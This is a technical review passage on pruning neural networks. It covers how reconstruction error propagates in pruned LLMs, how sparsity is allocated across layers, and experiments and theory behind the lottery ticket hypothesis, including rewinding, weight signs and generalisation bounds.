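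Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, found that the error rises steeply with depth in models pruned this way, and called this "reconstruction error explosion". They also argue that a larger error in one layer raises a lower bound on the error in the next. Their bound multiplies the incoming squared error by the square of the next matrix's smallest nonzero singular value, which is the least the matrix can stretch a vector orthogonal to its null space. The bound can fail if the error lies in the null space, because the matrix sends that error to zero. The singular value can also be far below 1, so even when the bound holds, it does not prove that errors grow.

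The total error can also rise while each layer's error shrinks as it passes through later layers. If every layer reduces the incoming error by 10% and adds an error of 1, the total is 1 after the first layer, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third, and it keeps rising towards 10.

To separate these effects, one can disturb only one layer. *SlimGPT* (2024) does this by pruning only the first layer of LLaMA-7B, and the resulting error grows with depth. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise at different layers of LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and measured the error relative to the size of the signal. Noise of 1%, about the size of the errors that pruning causes, grew when added in early layers but shrank steadily with depth when added in middle or late layers. Noise of 0.01% grew from every layer they tested.

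The product-of-norms bound does not describe this behaviour because it multiplies every error by the same factor, whereas the measured factor depends on the size of the error. Jing and colleagues suggest that tiny errors pass through the network almost linearly, while larger ones trigger nonlinear parts such as normalisation and the softmax, which damp them. The bound must also hold for the smallest errors, so damping that affects only larger ones cannot tighten it.

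The growth of the tiny errors is less certain than the damping. Jing and colleagues list 16-bit arithmetic among their experimental settings, and rounding to half precision can change a number by up to about 0.05%. If they also used it for the noise tests, rounding could account for some of the growth. They argue that the smooth transition between the two regimes rules out numerical artefacts, but rounding errors could also produce a smooth transition.

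Layer errors of the same size can also have different effects on the output. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares repairing a pruned model one matrix at a time with repairing a whole transformer block at once. Both methods leave similar errors in each matrix when it receives its original inputs, but block-wise repair almost always gives better predictions.

### Dividing the deletions among layers

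If 70% of a model's weights must go, the simplest choice is to delete 70% in every layer. Huang and colleagues instead increase the deleted fraction in equal steps, so that layer i of L loses

sᵢ = S − β(L − 1)/2 + β(i − 1),

where S is the average fraction and β the step. With 32 layers, S = 0.7 and β = 0.01, the first layer loses 54.5% of its weights and the last 85.5%. Since no layer can lose more than 100%, β can be at most 0.019, and nine trials are enough to search this range in steps of 0.002.

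The justification assumes that each layer multiplies the incoming error by a constant c > 1 and adds its own error. Under this assumption, swapping the pruning fractions of two neighbouring layers lowers the total error if the earlier layer had the larger fraction. This proves that any given set of fractions works best in increasing order, but not that the fractions should increase in equal steps.

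They also minimise the sum of the errors over all layers, although only the last layer's output determines the prediction. Which layers to protect for the sake of that output depends on c. With 32 layers and c = 1.1, an error from the first layer affects the output 19 times as much as one from the last. With c = 0.9, it affects the output only 0.04 times as much, so pruning should remove more weights from the early layers.

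Jing and colleagues therefore measure how much of each layer's error reaches the network's output, then prune more weights from layers whose errors shrink along the way and fewer from the rest. They apply this correction to OWL, a method that keeps more weights in layers with many unusually large activations. The table shows their results with Wanda at 70% sparsity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 5 is equivalent to guessing among five equally likely words.

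| Allocation | Perplexity, LLaMA-2-7B | Perplexity, LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.12 | 4.88 |
| Same fraction in every layer | 72.90 | 46.61 |
| OWL | 30.55 | 16.69 |
| OWL with correction | 23.19 | 16.73 |
| Equal steps | 22.00 | 16.94 |

The correction helped the smaller model considerably but not the larger one. A random correction of the same kind made the smaller model worse, with a perplexity of 36.72. The equal steps did about as well as the corrected method even though c is not constant, probably because they prune less from the early layers, where errors do grow. Huang and colleagues also ran a 33-hour search over all 32 fractions for the smaller model, which reached a perplexity of 22.10, compared with 22.16 for their 18-minute method. At 50% sparsity the allocation makes little difference, with a perplexity of 6.92 for equal fractions and 6.82 for equal steps.

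Correcting the remaining weights after pruning can matter as much as how the pruning is allocated. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an AI agent that was trying to fix a faulty pruning mask and found a simple correction that lowered perplexity by 18% to 50% on models with 125 million to 9 billion weights.

Repair can also change which layers are best to remove. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 models with groups of layers removed. Removing layers from separate parts of the model worked best without repair, but removing one continuous block worked best when a linear map replaced the missing layers. Methods that chose the layers without considering the repair missed the best repaired result by up to 189%.

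## Tickets that are trained: the experiments and what the proofs explain

The error bounds for trained networks apply when the remaining weights keep their trained values or are refitted to the trained network. Frankle and Carbin instead kept only the mask and trained the subnetwork again from its original random weights.

### The original experiments

The procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, works in rounds. Each round trains the network, deletes the 20% of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitude, and resets the others to their initial values. About 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain after n rounds, so seven rounds leave 21% and fifteen leave about 3.5%.

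Frankle and Carbin's main example from 2018 is LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss in 38% fewer training steps than the full network. Accuracy peaked with 13.5% of the weights left, more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network, and fell back to the full network's level when 3.6% were left. Tickets from small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

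As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew fresh random weights. With 21% of LeNet's weights left, the network with its original initial weights learned 2.5 times as fast as those with fresh weights and ended half a percentage point more accurate. Networks with fresh weights fell below the full network's accuracy at about that size, while those with the original weights did so only when 2.9% of the weights were left. The pattern of connections alone therefore could not explain the result. The ticket's weights also moved further during training than the network's other weights, which suggests that the ticket did not succeed because its weights started near their trained values.

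They also conjectured, without testing it, that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork. A larger network would then be easier to train because it contains more candidates.

### Fresh weights and the learning rate

The result was weaker in deeper networks. On VGG-19, a larger image network, Frankle and Carbin found no tickets at the usual learning rate (training step size) of 0.1. They did find them when they raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, and the smallest had 1.5% of the weights. For a small residual network, this warmup did not help at a rate of 0.1.

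Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, argued that the learning rate explained the whole effect. They deleted weights in one step and compared the original initial weights with fresh ones on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Weights deleted | Learning rate | Original initial weights | Fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95% | 0.01 | 92.58% | 91.83% |
| VGG-16 | 95% | 0.1 | 93.18% | 93.05% |
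| ResNet-50 | 80% | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |

The original weights clearly helped only at the low learning rate, and fresh weights trained at the high rate did better than either original or fresh weights trained at the low rate.

Frankle and Carbin replied that the difference depends on sparsity. They confirmed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random initial values. When they removed more, the original initial values mattered, and with learning-rate warmup they found tickets after removing 98.5% of the weights. This shows that such a network can contain tickets, but finding them depended on a modified training schedule.

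Liu and colleagues' broader claim was about deleting whole filters. After removing filters from a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, they reached 72.56% accuracy by fine-tuning the trained weights and 73.03% by training the same small architecture from scratch. They concluded that the architecture mattered more than the inherited weights. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion after changing the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned for 20 passes through ImageNet at the original training's lowest learning rate. With a longer schedule that began at a higher rate, the pruned network outperformed the one trained from scratch. Keeping the trained weights also worked better in Liu and colleagues' own ImageNet experiments when they deleted single weights. A ResNet-50 without 60% of its convolutional weights reached 76.09% after fine-tuning and 74.91% from scratch.

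### Resetting to an early training step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found when the original procedure fails. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, showing each the examples in a different random order. They measured the error of networks whose weights lie on the straight line between the two trained copies. For example, if a weight ends at 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, the network halfway along uses 0.4. They call the starting point stable if the error along this line rises by less than 2 percentage points.

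Only LeNet was stable at initialisation. For the other full networks, the error between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing. Tickets followed the same pattern, and they matched the full network only when they were stable:

| Network and data | Full network | Ticket from initial weights | Same mask, fresh weights | Training before the ticket is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | None |
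| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 3.5% |

This suggested a fix called rewinding, which resets the remaining weights to their values at an early training step instead of their initial values. When Frankle and colleagues rewound to a step late enough for stability, the tickets of all four larger networks matched the full networks. ResNet-20 tickets did so with as little as 13.4% of the weights, and VGG-16 tickets with as little as 1.2%. Random masks stopped matching the full networks at 80% and 16.8%, respectively.

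But rewinding changes the claim, because the weights at step 500 already reflect some training on the data and the subnetwork no longer comes from a random network. Frankle and colleagues therefore renamed these subnetworks from "winning tickets" to "matching" subnetworks. For the larger networks, their experiments show that sparse subnetworks can complete the training from an early point, which is weaker than the original hypothesis.

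### Masks that work before training

If magnitude pruning picks out useful connections, its masks might improve an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2019. They trained a digit-recognition network, computed the mask and applied it to the initial weights. Accuracy rose from about 10%, which is chance, to nearly 40%. Keeping only the large weights that had also kept their sign during training raised it to about 80%, and replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised it to 86%. On CIFAR-10, the best results from these two methods were 24% and 41%. Masks found by direct search did far better, as earlier sections described.

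They explain this by arguing that masking is itself a kind of training, because it moves some weights toward their trained values. Suppose one weight goes from 0.3 to 0.02 during training and another goes from 0.3 to 0.8. Magnitude pruning sets the first to 0, close to its trained value, while the second goes back to 0.3.

To check this, Zhou and colleagues froze the deleted weights at their initial values instead of zero, and the tickets usually trained worse. They then set a deleted weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero, and froze it at its initial value otherwise. This worked as well as ordinary pruning, and better at high sparsity.

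In July 2026, Christopherson and colleagues applied masks from iterative magnitude pruning to untrained networks on FashionMNIST. With 90% of the weights deleted, the networks reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 8.9% for random masks. Edge-popup's masks were clearly better than those from magnitude pruning at that sparsity, but about equal with 95% deleted. A trained ticket's mask can contain much of the solution, but the untrained networks remain far less accurate than trained ones.

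### Shuffling the mask

Finding a ticket by magnitude pruning requires training the full network first, often fifteen times or more. Several methods use less computation by choosing the mask at initialisation, for example by estimating how strongly each weight affects the loss. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested whether it matters which particular connections these masks keep. They shuffled each mask within every layer, changing which weights the layer keeps but not how many.

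Shuffling the masks chosen at initialisation left accuracy unchanged or improved it, and drawing fresh weights did no harm. The only useful information in these masks was the fraction of weights to keep in each layer. Shuffling masks from magnitude pruning after training did reduce accuracy. Pruning after training also allowed much sparser networks. VGG-16 kept its full accuracy with up to 93.1% of its weights deleted after training, compared with 59% for the best methods at initialisation.

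Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling and redrawing barely changed the distribution of the kept weights in each layer. This fits the result but does not explain why methods that prune at initialisation fail to find better connections. A direct search can find them. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* treats the choice of mask as an optimisation problem, and its tickets pass tests of this kind.

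Even when the choice of mask matters, more than one mask may work well. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes networks trained repeatedly from the same initial weights with the data in different orders. Magnitude pruning deleted certain weights in some runs but kept them in others.

### Why pruning in rounds works

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked what information a mask from the end of training provides to a network near the beginning. A mask that keeps 1,000 weights restricts training to a 1,000-dimensional subspace, in which all other weights are zero. They found that, at high sparsity, a round of pruning succeeds when this subspace passes through the low-error region around the previous round's solution. Error did not rise along the straight line between the previous solution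 and the new one when a round succeeded, but it did when a round failed.

Training from the rewound weights also has to lead back to this region. Paul and colleagues tested this by randomly perturbing those weights by as much as the next deletion would change them. Whenever pruning succeeded, training from the perturbed weights led back to the same region. Deleting weights can therefore cause a large immediate error that retraining removes. The error bounds in the previous section do not account for this recovery.

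They also estimated how much one round can delete. Near a trained solution, they approximate the error by a quadratic bowl. Let rᵢ be the distance one can move in direction i before the error exceeds the tolerance, so flat directions have a large rᵢ. If the deletion moves the weights a distance R, the fraction deleted should be below the average of

rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

over all directions. For example, if rᵢ is 3R in 30% of the directions and R/3 in the rest, the limit is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. The bowl gets steeper as the network gets sparser, so later rounds must delete less.

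The formula treats the subspace as random, and its predictions of when random deletion would fail were fairly accurate. Magnitude pruning could sometimes delete more weights, because small weights tend to lie in flat directions. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, adapting the fraction deleted each round to the loss landscape reduced the number of rounds from 11 to 7. Retraining between rounds is necessary because it produces new small weights to delete, and fine-tuning at a low learning rate produces fewer of them.

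### The role of signs

Zhou and colleagues found that small networks trained well from fresh weights if each weight had the same sign as the initial weight it replaced. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, proved for a single neuron why signs can matter. Their network is f(x) = aσ(wx), the target is σ(x), and a and w start with equal magnitude. This network already has the correct mask, since the target needs only one connection in and one out.

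If w is positive, the neuron is active where the target equals x. Training in very small steps then follows

da/dt = c·w(1 − aw) and dw/dt = c·a(1 − aw),

where c is a positive constant. When a is also positive, both weights change until aw = 1, which is the target. When a is negative, both shrink to zero. If w is negative, the neuron is active only where the target is zero, and both weights shrink again. Training therefore succeeds for one sign pattern out of four. A random draw fails with probability 3/4, even though the mask is perfect.

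During the first round of training, extra inputs can keep the neuron active on some examples with positive x, so a negative w can become positive. Iterative magnitude pruning then removes the extra inputs but also resets w to its negative initial value, so the next round fails. A variant called learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained weights, including the corrected sign of w, and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. This lowers the failure probability in the example to 1/2. The remaining failures come from a, which cannot change sign under the theorem's assumptions of noiseless data and small initial weights.

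Researchers disagreed about whether signs are enough in large networks, since earlier experiments had failed to transfer them. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) traced the failure to normalisation layers, because the experiments had also reset the trained parameters of these layers. Its method trains and prunes a network while randomly mixing these parameters with their initial values, so that the network learns to work with either. The method then transfers only the mask and the signs to a new random network and trains it.

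On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 27% of its parameters reached 74.65% accuracy this way, compared with 75.26% for the full network. With 14% of its parameters, it reached 73.65%. An MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions or attention, reached 59.17% with 21% of its parameters, compared with 59.57% for the full network. The magnitudes of the initial weights therefore matter much less than the first control experiment suggested.

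But the method overwrites signs. About half of the kept weights in a fresh random network start with the wrong sign, so the result is usually not a subnetwork of that network. Finding the right signs also requires training a large network first. Oh and colleagues therefore still describe finding a winning ticket as an open problem. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) agree in *Sign-In to the Lottery* that correct signs are sufficient and that methods applied at initialisation fail to find them. They rewrite the weights in a form that makes sign changes easier during sparse training. This narrows but does not close the gap with networks pruned after dense training.

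### Where the hypothesis stood in 2025 and 2026

Interest in trained tickets as a practical tool has declined. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says that the phenomenon is real but has not led to a practical method. It quotes Frankle himself as saying, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets".

The main obstacle is still the amount of computation the search takes. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) describes the slow iterative process as still necessary. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) disputes this and reports better accuracy from pruning gradually within one training run. The disagreement is partly about the goal, because gradual pruning can produce a good sparse network without testing whether that network could have trained alone from its initial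 weights.

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies small models whose hidden neurons compute features that can be read off directly. In these models a ticket consists of places that start close to the final features, so it requires both the mask and the initial values. This doesn't fit easily with the transfer of signs alone, although small models and ImageNet networks may well differ.

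For language models, the evidence supports weaker versions of the claim. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that researchers found tickets in transformers by rewinding to an early training step. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study of transformers that came close to full performance after a one-third reduction in size. It also covers two 2020 studies that found good subnetworks in BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text. Those subnetworks start from pre-trained weights, so they show that a trained model can be fine-tuned in sparse form but provide little evidence about random networks. Even BERT's worst subnetworks could be fine-tuned well, which suggests that pre-training matters more than the exact mask in BERT.

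Testing the original claim on a large language model would mean repeating its pre-training many times.

### What the existence theorems explain

The survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* both cite the proof of Malach and colleagues in support of the original hypothesis, although the proof concerns strong tickets. A strong ticket as accurate as the trained full network would also be a trained ticket, after zero training steps. But connecting the theorems to the experiments requires several further premises.

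The proofs don't show that networks of ordinary width are large enough to contain strong tickets. Burkholz's constructions used a block of 10 to 15 random neurons for each input, and a digit image has 784 inputs, one per pixel. LeNet's first hidden layer has 300 neurons, enough for only 20 to 30 blocks, so the constructions guarantee nothing for LeNet on full images. Yet Zhou and colleagues found a mask that gave the same architecture 97.8% accuracy with untrained weights. Strong tickets can evidently exist at widths far below those in the proofs, perhaps because accuracy on real images is much easier to achieve than closeness to a target on every input.

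The theorems also do not show that magnitude pruning finds the right mask. The masks in the proofs depend on sums of weights, and a small weight may be necessary to reach the right sum. Magnitude pruning instead selects weights by their size after training, and its masks leave the untrained network well short of full accuracy. The subset sum argument therefore does not explain the success of iterative magnitude pruning, which is evidence about training.

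Training can fail even with a good mask. The clearest example is the single neuron, where training fails from three of the four sign patterns despite the correct mask. Strong tickets avoid this problem because the weights selected for them already have suitable signs. A trained ticket starts with weights that do not yet solve the task, and whether gradient descent can fix them depends on their signs, the learning rate and the amount of earlier training.

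### Theory for training a sparse network

In *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?* (2021), Shuai Zhang and colleagues address trained tickets directly by analysing how many examples are needed to train a pruned network. They consider networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs. They assume that a sparse target network produced the labels and that the mask keeps all of the target's connections. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights that each hidden neuron keeps. If pruning leaves each neuron 28 of its 784 inputs, training needs about 1/28 as many examples as it would without pruning.

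Deleting unnecessary weights also enlarges the region around the correct solution where the loss is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck. This is one reason tickets might learn faster than full networks. But training has to start inside that region, which the analysis ensures with a special initialisation, and the mask is assumed to be given. The theorem doesn't show whether magnitude pruning would find such a mask or whether ordinary random weights would start close enough.

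Another line of theory asks why a sparse network performs well on new data. The simplest argument counts masks. If the random weights are fixed before anyone sees the data, and N masks are possible, then with probability at least 1 − δ every mask satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of independent training examples. This follows from a standard concentration inequality and the union bound over masks. Sparse masks are fewer, so the bound improves as the network shrinks.

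For LeNet with 3.6% of its weights, the entropy formula from the discussion of sparsity gives about 59,500 bits for the mask. With 55,000 training images, the bound limits the gap between test and training error to 61 percentage points. Also counting the ticket's roughly 9,600 trained values, at 8 bits each, raises this limit to 93 points. The actual test error is below 2%, so the counting argument explains why sparsity could help, but its bound is far too loose to explain the measured accuracy.

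PAC-Bayes bounds can do better because they replace the count with a measure of how far the trained network has moved from a distribution chosen before training. The survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues describes a 2022 analysis by Keitaro Sakamoto and Issei Sato that applies this to winning tickets. Sakamoto and Sato use a distribution in which each weight is either exactly zero or close to a chosen value, and they find that the distance from the initial weights has a significant effect. Rewinding makes such bounds harder to apply because weights from an early training step depend on the data. They cannot be the centre of a distribution chosen in advance unless the bound sets aside the examples used up to that step.
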